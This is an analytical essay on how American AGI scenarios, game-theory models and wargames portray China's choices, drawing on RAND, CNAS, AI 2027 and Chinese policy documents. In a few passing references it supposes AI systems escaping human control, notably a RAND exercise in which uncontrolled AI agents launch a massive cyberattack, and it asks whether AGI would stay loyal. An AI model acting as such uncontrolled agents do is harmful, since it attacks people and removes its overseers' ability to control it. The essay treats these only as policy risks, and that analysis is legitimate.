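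Chinese politics matters more in Authoritarian Advantage, where China prevails by spreading AGI through its economy faster than anyone else. It also wins influence in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East by offering surveillance technology, infrastructure and shared computing power. This strategy at least differs from an American one. But the scenario assumes that AGI favours centralised rule and that China can replace low-skilled workers with "loyal AIs". A Party that puts its own security above other goals would want to know whether AGI would be loyal before handing over the work, and might slow down to find out.

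### Waking up

Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that China's leaders had not yet understood how much AGI mattered. He predicted that once they did, they would make an extraordinary effort and have a real chance of catching up, by building power stations and data centres faster than the United States could while stealing American algorithms. He had decent arguments that China could catch up, because it builds infrastructure very quickly and he thought American labs had poor security. His prediction that China would make such an effort depended mostly on his own case that superintelligence would be militarily decisive. He expected Beijing to reach the same conclusion as the signs became clearer.

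*AI 2027* has China's leader commit to the AI race in mid-2026, in a section headed "China Wakes Up". He has long preferred manufacturing and distrusted software companies, but hawks in the Party warn him that he can't ignore the race any longer. He begins to nationalise AI research around a fictional company, DeepCent, and sends most new chips to a guarded site at a nuclear power plant. Early in 2027, Chinese spies steal an advanced American model. Later that year, some hardliners favour invading Taiwan, the source of most advanced chips, but the leadership is wary and quietly explores an arms control treaty.

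*AI 2027* gives Beijing a more active role than any other scenario does. The leader has views of his own and changes them, his advisers want different things, and he responds to events more than once. But the range of opinion is narrow. Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* both describe coming to believe that AGI will be decisive as waking up, which implies that anyone who disagrees has not yet understood. Neither imagines Chinese officials who study the American labs closely, understand what they are attempting and still conclude that being a year late would be tolerable. Such officials might be mistaken, but plenty of informed Americans agree with them. A scenario in which Beijing must either adopt the author's view or remain ignorant is mirror-imaging, even if its Chinese detail is convincing.

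*AI 2027* was published with supporting research on computing power, timelines, the speed of AI progress, the goals AI systems might develop and the security of AI labs, but no comparable study of Chinese elite politics. Its account of the model's theft is therefore better supported than its account of the leader's change of heart. The year 2027 had been the team's single most likely date for AGI, according to a note added in late 2025, but their median estimates were somewhat later. A delay would change the Chinese storyline too, since China would have more time to make its own chips and less reason to risk action against Taiwan.

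In early 2026, China's AI companies did not look close to merging. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, a CNAS report on the dangers of Chinese AI, counted at least seven developers with advanced systems, and described Tencent, ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu competing for users over the Lunar New Year with gifts and television promotions. This doesn't refute *AI 2027*, which has the merger start only in mid-2026 and take about a year, but it means China's leader would have had to force many commercial rivals to work together.

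### A Beijing that stays behind

Some scenarios have the opposite problem, because China does almost nothing. In The New '90s, named after the decade when the United States had no serious rival, American companies reach AGI in close partnership with their government. Everyone else is more than a year behind in building it and years behind in using it. Pavel and colleagues suggest several causes for the delay, including export controls and better security at American labs. They then assume that America's adversaries are too weak to challenge it. They don't describe how Beijing viewed the approaching American lead or what it tried while it still had time.

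Anthropic argues more fully for a similar outcome. It says computing power is the most important input to AI and that Chinese companies, which can't legally get enough advanced chips, stay close to American ones by two illicit routes. They smuggle chips or rent them in foreign data centres, and they use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. In the first of Anthropic's two scenarios, Washington closes both routes, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. In the second it doesn't, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China then benefits from faster adoption at home, cheap exports and a stronger force of military hackers.

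Both of Anthropic's scenarios for 2028 depend on what Washington decides. Beijing has the same goals in both and differs only in its means. Anthropic supports its description of those goals by citing the surveillance of ethnic minorities in Xinjiang, the Chinese military's purchases of DeepSeek models, and the tens of billions of dollars the state has put into AI and chips. It also rejects the idea of a race with a finish line after which one side has won for good.

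Anthropic's scenario is weakest on how Beijing would behave if it were losing. Anthropic expects an overwhelming American advantage to be "a powerful deterrent to aggression" and to give Washington leverage to obtain Chinese cooperation. It offers no evidence about how much risk China's leaders would accept to avoid ending up in that position. Yet it also argues that those leaders already believe AI will shape the military balance. If so, they would want above all to prevent an American lead of up to two years, and they would have time to act while it was opening up. Deterrence might still hold, since a country that far behind could expect to lose any fight it started. But Anthropic would have to argue for that, and some Americans expect the reverse. The theory of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) holds that states will sabotage a rival that gets too close to dominance.

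Anthropic does quote Chinese sources. Executives at Chinese labs say that a shortage of chips is holding them back, and an article in a state-owned outlet calls distillation the "back door" on which the country's labs depend. After Anthropic released a model that was very good at finding software flaws, a Chinese security analyst compared it to an automatic Gatling gun facing people who were still sharpening their swords. These remarks are useful evidence about companies and their engineers, but they are little evidence of what Xi believes.

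Anthropic takes the Chinese executives' complaints as confirmation that export controls work, but when Chinese officials and state media call the controls futile, it says they are probably trying to influence American policy. That may well be right, though the executives have an interest too, because they may hope that saying they are desperate for chips will persuade someone to sell them some. Anthropic itself competes with their companies and recommends restricting them. If it dismisses Chinese statements as manipulation whenever they contradict its argument, it is hard to see what a Chinese speaker could say that would count against that argument.

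### A mixture of motives

Writing for CNAS, Stokes asks whether China is pursuing AGI at all, as opposed to useful but less capable AI, a question most of the other texts don't address. He considers four interpretations of what is happening inside the country and thinks China's approach might be best understood as a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four.

He also judges that AGI is becoming a higher priority in Beijing's AI policy, but that it is not the guiding aim of China's AI researchers and companies, as it is in Silicon Valley, and may never become so. The government's priorities could therefore differ from those of researchers and companies. Officials could start funding AGI while most companies focused on winning customers, or an ambitious founder could get close to AGI while the Politburo was focused on manufacturing.

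A mixture like this complicates the report's four phases, which run from both countries pursuing AGI to both having it. The phases are symmetrical, and CNAS argues that each country's choices and risks will change as it gets closer to AGI. But if AGI is only one of several Chinese aims, a Chinese company could bring the country close to AGI without any leader having decided that it should. Washington would probably see this as a bid for dominance. Beijing might be almost as surprised, and would have to decide quickly whether to take over the project, hide it or stop it.

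CNAS also lists five ways AGI could shift power between the two countries: faster growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI, and later political effects. Most American scenarios concentrate on growth and weapons. A Party anxious about its survival might care at least as much about information and domestic politics, and those concerns could make it wary of an AGI built in China as well as one built in the United States.

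Two months before *Superpowers and AGI* appeared, the same think tank, CNAS, published a much more unified picture of Beijing. Remler describes a Party that erases the boundaries between the state, the military and private companies, and treats AI as an instrument of political control, economic dominance and great-power competition. He relies on Chinese laws and plans, including the 2017 intelligence law, which obliges every organisation to help the intelligence services. CNAS doesn't take institutional positions, so its papers can disagree. Remler and Stokes are also partly answering different questions. Remler shows what the Party could make a company do, while Stokes asks what the Party is trying to achieve. A government can have the legal power to commandeer every AI lab in the country without having decided that it wants AGI. Scenario writers can easily miss this if they base their picture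 of Beijing on a list of its powers.

### The case for making it up

RAND's exercises can be useful even if the Party would never order AGI in 12 months, because they examine how American officials would respond. Players take the roles of the president's senior national security officials, and Girven writes that the goal is "not prediction but preparedness". By his count, the team ran 52 sessions in about a year, using nine scenarios that include Two Moonshots, Cyber Surprise and Robot Insurgency.

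RAND's findings from Two Moonshots fit this defence. According to Girven, the six runs showed that the government needs credible ways to check technical claims, a framework for working with AI companies, rapid analysis of threats and the ability to act on short notice. These findings would be useful even if no Chinese leader ever considered such a programme. An unlikely Chinese choice may be a better test than a likely one, because officials won't have a plan ready for it.

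Pavel and colleagues defend their eight futures on similar grounds. They looked for the outcomes with the largest effects rather than the most probable ones, because even a small chance of catastrophe can justify preparation. They quote the American strategist Thomas Schelling, who warned that planners tend to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable. His warning is fair, but it also applies to their own work. American readers are already familiar with the idea of a Chinese crash programme or an all-out arms race. They are unfamiliar with the idea that Beijing might hear about an American AGI and not treat it as an emergency, and none of the scenarios in the table explores that possibility at any length.

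Stipulating Beijing's behaviour is therefore reasonable in a single exercise but harder to defend across a whole set. If the fictional Beijing nearly always either races or collapses, American officials practise responding only to those two behaviours and may never prepare for what Beijing actually does. Officials who have responded to a Chinese moonshot in an exercise may also be readier to believe a real report of one, although there is no direct evidence that this has happened.

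The defence also can't cover recommendations about China itself. RAND can invent a Chinese moonshot to test whether American officials can verify a technical claim, but it could not use that invention to show that the United States should sabotage Chinese laboratories, because whether sabotage is wise depends on what China is really doing and how it would react. SCSP asked the National Security Council to prepare options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that other countries had weaponised against the United States. Anthropic asked for tighter export controls. Both were recommending policies towards a real government, so they needed to be right about Beijing, which the designers of an exercise do not. Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* were making forecasts, and a forecast can't be defended as a stipulation either.

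Beijing seldom has a chance to respond to American moves in these scenarios. In *Two Moonshots*, it makes one decision, and the news in the next turn comes from an American company. Designers can give China its own player. In CSIS's *Red Kraken*, a July 2026 exercise, an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine played Beijing against members of Congress. An exercise about using force would need a similar player, since China's response could matter more than the opening American move.

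The exercise that CNAS proposes, on stopping a Chinese AGI programme, could well involve force. At an online event, Stokes discussed measures as extreme as espionage and military strikes on Chinese data centres, and said that agencies including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify them. That is a sensible starting point for the exercise, because the players would have to assess the evidence about China. This benefit could easily be lost if the first briefing presented China as a month from AGI and planning to use it for conquest, since the players would then only have to choose targets. They would learn more from evidence like that in Stokes's own report, in which AGI is becoming more prominent in official plans, companies are mostly interested in something else, and there is no clear sign of what Xi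 has decided. The players might then fail to agree on whether China was pursuing AGI at all. In Two Moonshots, players never have to settle that question, because the intelligence agencies have answered it before the first turn.

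## How do game models and exercises decide what China does?

In some scenarios, such as Two Moonshots, the writer decides what Beijing does. Other researchers try to work it out with a mathematical game, in which China picks whatever serves it best, or an exercise, in which someone plays China. American assumptions can enter either method unnoticed, though both look more objective than inventing a Chinese decision. A modeller may give China the same payoffs and beliefs as the United States, and Americans may choose China's moves in an exercise.

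### Two countries, one set of payoffs

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the race as a game in which two countries choose once, at the same time, between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that is faster because it neglects safety. In the model, exactly one of the two countries always reaches AGI.

The winner receives A and the other country receives a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same strategy, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x, below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which accounts for dangers such as an AGI that nobody controls, new weapons of mass destruction or a great-power conflict.

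The table gives one country's expected payoff for each outcome. The numbers are invented for illustration, with A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.25.

| What the countries do | Expected payoff | If c = 10 | If c = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay at baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | 60 | 60 |
| This country accelerates alone | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 70 | 50 |
| This country stays at baseline alone | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 30 | 10 |
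| Both accelerate | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 50 | 30 |

When c is 10, a country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does. It gets 70 instead of 60 if the rival is cautious, and 50 instead of 30 if the rival accelerates. Both countries therefore accelerate and get 50 each, although they would each get 60 if both were cautious. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which two RAND mathematicians devised in 1950. When c is 30, a country does better by being cautious if its rival is cautious, getting 60 instead of 50, but it still does better by accelerating if its rival accelerates, getting 30 instead of 10. Game theorists call this a coordination game. It has two stable outcomes, one where both countries are cautious and one where both accelerate, and both countries prefer the first.

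In general, the better chance of winning that a country gets by accelerating is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 20 in this example. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this value is more than c and in a coordination game if it is less.

The danger affects a country's choice only if its rival is cautious. Once the rival has accelerated, both countries will bear c anyway, so the other might as well accelerate too, however large c is. In the coordination game, each country's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do. If American officials wrongly assume that China will race, their best reply in the model is to race. China's best reply is then to race too, which would make the assumption come true and look like a good forecast afterwards.

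### Playing more than once

AI programmes run for years, so Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly. In each round, AGI does not arrive with probability p, in which case the countries collect a return on their progress so far and play again. When AGI does arrive, the game ends with the payoffs above.

Suppose first that each country must keep to one strategy until the end. Mutual caution is stable if:

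((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

C is the return per round when both countries are cautious, and F is the return to a country that accelerates alone. Caution is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely in any one round, the prize for winning is small, the shared danger is large, or careful development brings high returns in the meantime. With the invented numbers, c = 10 and p = 0.9, C has to exceed F by about 1.1 per round, but if p is only 0.5, it has to exceed F by 10. This condition is hard to meet in a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that accelerates alone might well get a higher return in the meantime.

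Cooperation is easier if each country can respond to what the other has done. Abraham and colleagues consider a "grim trigger", in which both stay cautious until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. Suppose each country gets 5 per round if both are cautious, 4 if both accelerate and 6 if it accelerates alone. With p = 0.9, permanent mutual caution is worth 105 to each country. Accelerating alone for good would be worth 124, so a country that expected no response would do it. A country that expected the trigger would stay cautious, because accelerating would get it only about 90.

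The threat works only if each country can tell that the other has accelerated, which is why Abraham and colleagues emphasize verification so much. If they are right, Washington might benefit more from being able to inspect Chinese data centres than from a promise.

### Where the countries can differ

Abraham and colleagues give the two countries in their model the same payoffs, information and view of the benefits and risks, so the countries can choose different strategies but not for different reasons. They acknowledge this, and list unequal payoffs, private information and differing perceptions as subjects for future work. They also cite evidence that the United States may be more focused on building the most capable models and China on diffusion, the spread of AI through the economy. But their model combines the gains from building AGI and from using it in a single payoff, so this distinction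 can't affect the result.

If the American numbers and c = 10 stay the same, but Beijing thinks coming second is worth 80 because it expects to adopt AGI quickly once somebody else has built it, then accelerating is worth only 0.25 × 20 = 5 to Beijing. That is less than the shared danger, so Beijing would stay cautious if Washington did. But Washington accelerates anyway, so Beijing faces the danger regardless and gains 5 by accelerating too.

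Both countries race, just as they did when they were identical, but the right American policy is different because this China would match American restraint, whereas the original would take advantage of it. An official in Washington who saw only that China was racing could not tell which China he was dealing with.

Even this half-interested Beijing joins the race because the payoffs in the one-shot game leave out the resources that racing uses, such as chips, power stations and engineers taken from other work. If including them lowered Beijing's payoff from racing by more than 5, it would stay out, even if America accelerated.

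### The same payoffs with different beliefs

Countries with identical payoffs can also behave differently if they disagree about how likely AGI is to be decisive. Suppose a state faces a racing rival. Let q be the probability it assigns to AGI being decisive, L the loss it would avoid by racing if AGI is decisive, and c what the state itself would spend on racing (not the shared danger in the RAND model). The state races if q × L is greater than c.

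With L = 10 and c = 2, the threshold is q = 0.2. A state that puts the probability of AGI being decisive at 0.6 races, because spending 2 avoids an expected loss of 6. A state that puts it at 0.1 doesn't race, because it would spend 2 to avoid an expected loss of only 1. L and c are the same for both states, so only their beliefs differ. If China's estimate were 0.1, a modeller who believed 0.6 and assumed China did too would wrongly predict that China would race.

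The same calculation shows that the doubtful state could still join the race. If watching the Americans race persuaded it to raise its estimate from 0.1 to 0.25, it would cross the threshold and start racing, even though its interests had not changed. A high cost can also hide what a state believes. A state with an estimate of 0.6 would hold back if a chip shortage raised its cost of racing to 7, and from outside it might look just like the doubtful state. If both states had plenty of chips, only the one at 0.6 would race.

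Nobody has measured q for Xi Jinping, and it may not be stable. A real decision would also involve the risk of accidents and war, and the chance that racing would fail to close the gap. The example shows only that a modeller who knows China's interests perfectly could still get its behaviour wrong.

### A game with sabotage

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China but reaches a more hostile result. The economy grows most if the two cooperate, yet the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. A strategy is dominant if it is a player's best choice whatever the other side does. In this model, China would therefore sabotage the American programme even if Washington left China's alone, which is a strong assumption about a government that might fear retaliation.

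Root then adds wonder weapons, repeated play and preemptive strikes, and finds that each makes the competition worse. Cooperation can become possible once he includes dangers that accumulate, such as the misuse of AGI or its spread to other states. None of the additions he lists gives Washington and Beijing different beliefs.

The two RAND papers model the same rivalry but give very different impressions of China. In the first, China can only go fast or slowly, so the worst it can do is hurry. In the second, Root makes sabotage available, and China uses it. China's behavior in each paper depends heavily on the moves the model allows and the payoffs it assigns them, though a reader could easily mistake it for a finding about Beijing. Repeating the game can sustain caution in one paper but increases the pressure to compete in the other.

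### Is symmetry neutral?

Abraham and colleagues call their model "mathematically neutral". They say it gives policymakers an objective way to discuss the race and to distinguish dangers inherent in the technology from those that cooperation could remove.

This is a good defence of the model as a starting point. Two identical countries can end up in a dangerous race even if neither is greedy or ideological, so explaining such a race does not require a theory of Chinese ambition. Treating the countries as identical also guards against seeing Beijing as exotic. And because the assumptions are written down as numbers, a critic can change one and see how the result changes, which is much harder to do with the instincts of participants in an exercise.

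But treating both players alike assumes that they value the outcomes in the same way. If Beijing thinks second place is nearly as good as first, a model that gives it the American payoffs is wrong about Beijing. Chinese evidence can't correct the error, because the model must use the same A and B for both countries.

This objection doesn't affect most of Abraham and colleagues' conclusions, because they are conditional: if both countries think the prize outweighs the danger, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. But Abraham and colleagues also say the model suggests that incentives will continue to favour acceleration until the countries design ways to coordinate. That is a claim about the actual world, and it holds for China only if Beijing sees the prize and the danger roughly as the model assumes, or has decided that it must follow the Americans.

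The game also assumes that both countries have the same payoffs and know it, so neither can misjudge how the other values AGI. This rules out one of the more likely causes of trouble. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) records a warning from participants at a meeting in Washington that the two countries' different approaches to AI, combined with limited transparency, could increase the risk of miscalculation.

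### Who plays China

Like Two Moonshots, RAND's published exercises on the day after AGI usually put every player on the American side. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise that begins with a massive cyberattack on the United States. Players wanted very different responses depending on whether they thought the attacker was China, a terrorist group or a rogue AI. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. During that week, a Chinese government under suspicion might have denied involvement, offered help or put its forces on alert, but the published format has no Chinese team to make those choices.

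RAND limits these exercises to two hours and ten to 16 participants, with no preparation, so that it can repeat them with many different groups. It chooses players for their careers, institutional experience and knowledge. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that another exercise in the series drew 119 senior officials, analysts and subject-matter experts over ten sessions. Some of these people may know China very well. But a China specialist advising an American president can only say how Beijing might react, and the scenario continues as written even if that prediction is right.

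Exercises outside the AGI field have given China a team. In *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024), staff from George Mason University's National Security Institute (NSI) played China, responding turn by turn to two American councils, one made up of people and the other run by GPT-4. China could at least react to each council's moves, but employees of an American institute decided how. In Red Kraken, CSIS avoided that problem by using an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine, but the agent could go wrong in the same way as the mock Kremlin staff that Sherman Kent described.

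In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) give much more detail about who makes China's decisions. They reviewed 43 games of Intelligence Rising, an exercise that three of them had run between September 2020 and July 2024. One team plays the United States, one plays China, and two play technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses two policy actions and divides its research effort without knowing what the others are doing, and it can keep some of its choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happened. The designers also gave the teams formal victory conditions, so the China team did not have to work out all of China's goals for itself.

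Of the 43 games, 21 took place in Britain, seven in the United States, six in continental Europe and one in Singapore, and eight were fully online. A typical game had eight to 12 players. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues think made the players' actions more realistic. That is plausible for decisions about AI research, but their description of the participants doesn't cover nationality or knowledge of China. Chinese players or China specialists may have taken part, but a reader can't tell which Chinese decisions came from them.

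The facilitators matter almost as much as the players, because they decide on the spot whether an action such as nationalising a company succeeds. The three facilitators whose games Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed have doctorates in the history and philosophy of science, computer science and management information systems. They acknowledge that they helped design the game, recruited new facilitators through their own networks and steered its stories, sometimes unintentionally.

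Several patterns in the games look like common Western beliefs about China. The Chinese government and its technology company effectively acted as one, and their players spent most of their turns at the same table. Nationalisation was easier in China than in the United States, and Chinese policy on AI risk was generally more consistent. Some of this may be true. But the games had only two company teams, so they left little room for the rivalry among Chinese developers that a real government would have to manage.

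In quite a few games, the side losing the race attacked the leader to stop it from reaching the most advanced AI. American teams did this as well as Chinese ones, so China was not simply cast as the aggressor. This suggests that players with little else in common found a last-minute attack natural, though the formal victory conditions may have encouraged them. It is weak evidence that Xi would find such an attack natural too.

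Role-play has advantages over a fixed script. An American playing to win as China may notice how threatening an American lead looks to China, and may try something the designers had not considered. However, Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that even American citizens struggled to switch quickly from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. Playing a member of the Politburo Standing Committee is presumably harder, and a facilitator without deep knowledge of Chinese politics might not notice when a player got it wrong.

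Intelligence Rising is primarily a teaching exercise, which makes this less of a problem than it would be in a forecast. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who ran the games, write that the experience changed their views about the real world. They became significantly more worried about a direct military conflict over AI, and more willing to accept China "winning" the race, especially under an agreement that protected the autonomy of Western states. Both changes depend partly on how China behaved across dozens of games, whose players tended to come from groups interested in AI strategy and AI risk.

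## Do China's leaders think AGI is near and decisive?

China's leaders have endorsed work on what may be AGI, but their main published statements on AI don't show that they expect it soon or think the first country to build it will win. American analysts interpret this differently. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks the government treats AI as a powerful general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) think AGI is a national aim, and so does Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group. Both sides can cite Chinese documents, partly because the main Chinese term for AGI has two meanings.

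### One term, two translations

A Chinese official can use the term 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*) without choosing between "artificial general intelligence" and "general-purpose AI", because 通用 can mean either general or general-purpose. The first translation makes American readers think of machines that match people at almost everything, while the second would fit a chatbot that can translate a letter and also write a poem.

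Hannas and Chang think the translation problem is exaggerated. They told Kuo in an interview for The Diplomat that the researcher Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term for the same concept that his colleague Ben Goertzel was popularising in English as AGI. Hannas and Chang's team has studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and finds that writers use the two terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. *From Foundation Intelligence to General Intelligence* (Miao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey for a Chinese automation journal, is one example. AGI is therefore usually a safe translation in scientific papers.

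Politicians may not use "general" as scientists do, however, and even Chinese academics have more than one idea of what makes an AI general. In the philosophical essay *论通用人工智能之“通”*, Yan distinguishes AI that isn't confined to one field from AI that resembles human intelligence. A leader could want AI that works across fields without having thought much about whether it resembles human intelligence.

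### What the leadership has published

The table follows the term through the main national texts, with "general AI" as a neutral translation.

| Date | Text | Chinese wording | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | National AI plan | 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论 | Research on data-driven mathematical models and theories of general AI |
| April 2023 | Politburo meeting on the economy | 要重视通用人工智能发展 | Attach importance to developing general AI |
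| April 2025 | Politburo study session on AI | 突出应用导向 (no mention of general AI) | Emphasise applications |
| August 2025 | AI Plus plan | No direct reference to general AI, according to Chan | Spread AI through the economy and society |
| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | 探索通用人工智能发展路径 | Explore paths for developing general AI |

The 2023 sentence came five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* points out that no account of a Politburo meeting had promoted general AI before. Heide chose the more neutral translation of the term, while the South China Morning Post's *China’s leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* used "AGI". Zheshang Securities' *政治局会议有哪些值得关注？* (2023), a Chinese broker's note dated the day of the meeting, took the term to mean machines that think like people. It still drew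 ordinary industrial conclusions, recommending that investors look at smart cars, smart household appliances and smart care for the elderly.

The Party often explains brief policy phrases afterwards in its newspapers. People's Daily, the main one, published an article on general AI a couple of months after the meeting. Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, takes the article as evidence that the Politburo meant general-purpose AI, because it contrasts general AI with "specialized AI" built for particular tasks. But the passage he quotes also equates general AI with "strong AI" that draws inferences as a person does and, when given a new task, recalls related experience and solves the problem creatively. This is a fair description of human-level AI, so the article supports the translation "general-purpose AI" less than Chan suggests.

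The Star's *AI to drive China’s new wave of tech revolution, industrial transformation* (2023) describes a commentary from that June in which People's Daily expected AI to have practical uses, including office work, drug development, remote sensing and weather forecasting. The disputed translation of the Politburo's term therefore matters less than it seems. Even if the Politburo meant AGI in the full sense, it did not say when AGI would arrive or what would happen to the country that came second.

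On 25 April 2025, the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. At these sessions, an outside expert lectures and then Xi speaks. Xinhua's official summary, which CSET translated as *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), reports that Xi wanted AI development "strongly oriented toward applications", along with breakthroughs in basic theory, advanced chips and software. In the Chinese text, *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十次集体学习时强调*, Xi also admits that China still has weaknesses in basic theory and key technologies, and says it must face the gap squarely. So Xi thought China was behind in some respects and wanted to catch up, but the summary doesn't mention AGI.

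Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, relies heavily on another phrase from that session, 占领先机、赢得优势, which he translates as "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" and CSET's translator renders as "seize this critical moment and win superiority". No word in the Chinese phrase means "decisive", and 先机 is closer to a head start or the initiative. Xi evidently sees an advantage in being early in AI. Most governments think this about most important industries, and it doesn't imply a belief that the first country to reach AGI wins permanently.

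Johnson also argues that the cabinet's AI Plus plan of August 2025 made AGI a national goal, with milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035. The Chinese phrases he quotes from the plan are about AI agents, scientific models, "AI-native enterprises" and an "intelligent economy", and none contains 通用人工智能 (artificial general intelligence). He treats these technologies as applied AGI, much as SCSP did with "intelligentization".

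The Five-Year Plan is better evidence for his view. It mentions "general AI" in one sentence and "general-purpose large models" (通用大模型) in the next. Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, published in the newsletter ChinaTalk in 2026, concludes that "general AI" can no longer safely be read as "general-purpose AI". Her argument is good, because China already has general-purpose models and would not need to explore how to develop them. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI, presumably discounting the passing reference in 2017.

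The mention is still brief, and *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on LessWrong, complains that AGI got less than half a sentence in 140 pages. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) counts 30 mentions of AI in the plan and finds that most of the material repeats the AI Plus approach of putting AI to productive use. The word "explore" also implies neither a near date nor confidence in any one path. But Five-Year Plans influence budgets and officials' incentives for years, so even half a sentence can help a laboratory get money. The plan suggests that Beijing now thinks AGI is possible and worth some research, which is a real change from 2017, but it does not suggest alarm.

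### What the state pays for

The strongest evidence that AGI is a national aim comes from state-backed research. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes two projects in Wuhan. In 2021, Huawei, a local development zone and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences announced a platform for "autonomously controllable AGI", which would first supply AI to the city's companies. In the second project, scientists at an institute led by Peking University are building a "social simulator", a virtual society of millions in which officials can test policies and look for early signs of unrest. Hannas and colleagues think the developers expect their AI to learn from all this activity until it becomes AGI.

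They also cite a guide to AGI research projects for 2025 from China's main funder of basic science, and a 2024 call by Wu Zhaohui, then a vice minister of science, for the country to explore several routes to general AI. Wu had earlier predicted that ChatGPT would bring about a "new industrial revolution", according to CSIS's *Wu Zhaohui, Member of the Party Group and Vice Minister* (2023). He took AGI seriously and seems to have thought of it mainly in economic terms.

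The Chinese state is paying scientists who say openly that they want to build AGI, which is considerably more than a slogan. Hannas and colleagues go further, writing that China and the United States are racing to build it and that the national government shares DeepSeek's goal. For this claim, they cite DeepSeek's description of itself and their own earlier work on Chinese research institutes. But governments fund plenty of research that they don't expect to produce results soon. China's leaders could support the Wuhan projects because they think AGI is 20 years away, or because they want a social simulator whether or not it ever becomes intelligent.

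Johnson adds evidence from local governments. Beijing's city government published measures in May 2023 that included "exploring new paths toward AGI" through robots and systems modelled on the brain. Inner Mongolia held a general AI competition with more than 120 companies that December, and Anhui province offered subsidies worth millions of dollars to some winners of another contest. Heide considers the Beijing measures a clear shift towards the kind of AI that OpenAI and DeepMind were pursuing. Beijing called its need for computing power "urgent" and planned to subsidise computing power for teams building large models.

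Chan thinks the same measures differ little from ordinary AI policy, since they cover computing, data, models and applications. After the Politburo praised general AI, local officials also had good reason to apply that label to whatever they were already funding. Qian describes state-backed laboratories doing the reverse, presenting AGI research as a contribution to AI Plus. Both kinds of relabelling make it hard to tell from programme titles what the leadership wants.

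Johnson's best argument is that a government can pursue AGI and diffusion together. Putting AI into factories brings in money and political support, and research on the best models reduces dependence on foreigners. This weakens a common counterargument, that Beijing can't want AGI because it talks so much about hospitals and factories, but it doesn't show that Beijing is in a hurry to build AGI.

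### What a race would look like

In early 2025, ChinaTalk tested the idea of a race by staging a debate between two invented characters, a Believer and a Skeptic, and judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case. The Believer's strongest evidence was the Bank of China's promise of 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) for AI over five years. Officials from the main economic ministries attended the launch, and the bank's chairman said large models were reshaping the world's political and economic order. The Skeptic replied that this came to $28 billion a year, spread over chips, robots, drones, new materials and biological manufacturing. By comparison, Stargate, an OpenAI-led data centre project, was meant to spend $100 billion a year on computing power. The Skeptic also found a programme in which China's industry ministry named AGI as a priority, but it listed AGI alongside the metaverse and called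 for data centres with 1,024 AI chips.

Private investment followed a similar pattern. Alibaba promised about $52 billion over three years for AI and cloud computing, more than it had invested in the previous decade, but Amazon alone spent $78 billion in 2024. Brookings reported that by March, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026.

As the Believer argued, low spending is ambiguous evidence of what China's leaders believe, because a shortage of chips could hold back even a government convinced that AGI was close. The Skeptic reasonably replied that China added an estimated one million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, the size that American companies were building. But the chips were scattered among small data centres, and many were underused. A leadership that thought AGI was close could have ordered companies to pool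 them.

Chan looks at the same question through three choices that Beijing has made:

- It has limited imports of Nvidia's H200 chips to protect Chinese chipmakers, when a country racing to AGI would buy all it could get.
- It has not taken over the data centres of companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. The head of the National Data Administration describes the planned national computing network as a long-term project to make better use of scattered resources.
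- It promotes open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, although secrecy would protect a lead.

These choices are evidence about different beliefs. Restricting chip imports makes little sense if AGI is two years away, but is reasonable if it is 15 years away and China needs its own chips by then. The restrictions therefore suggest that Beijing doesn't think AGI is near, but they are weak evidence of how important Beijing thinks it would be. Giving models away is hard to reconcile with a belief that a small lead could be decisive, though it is less surprising in a country that is behind, since it has less to protect and can gain users and outside help.

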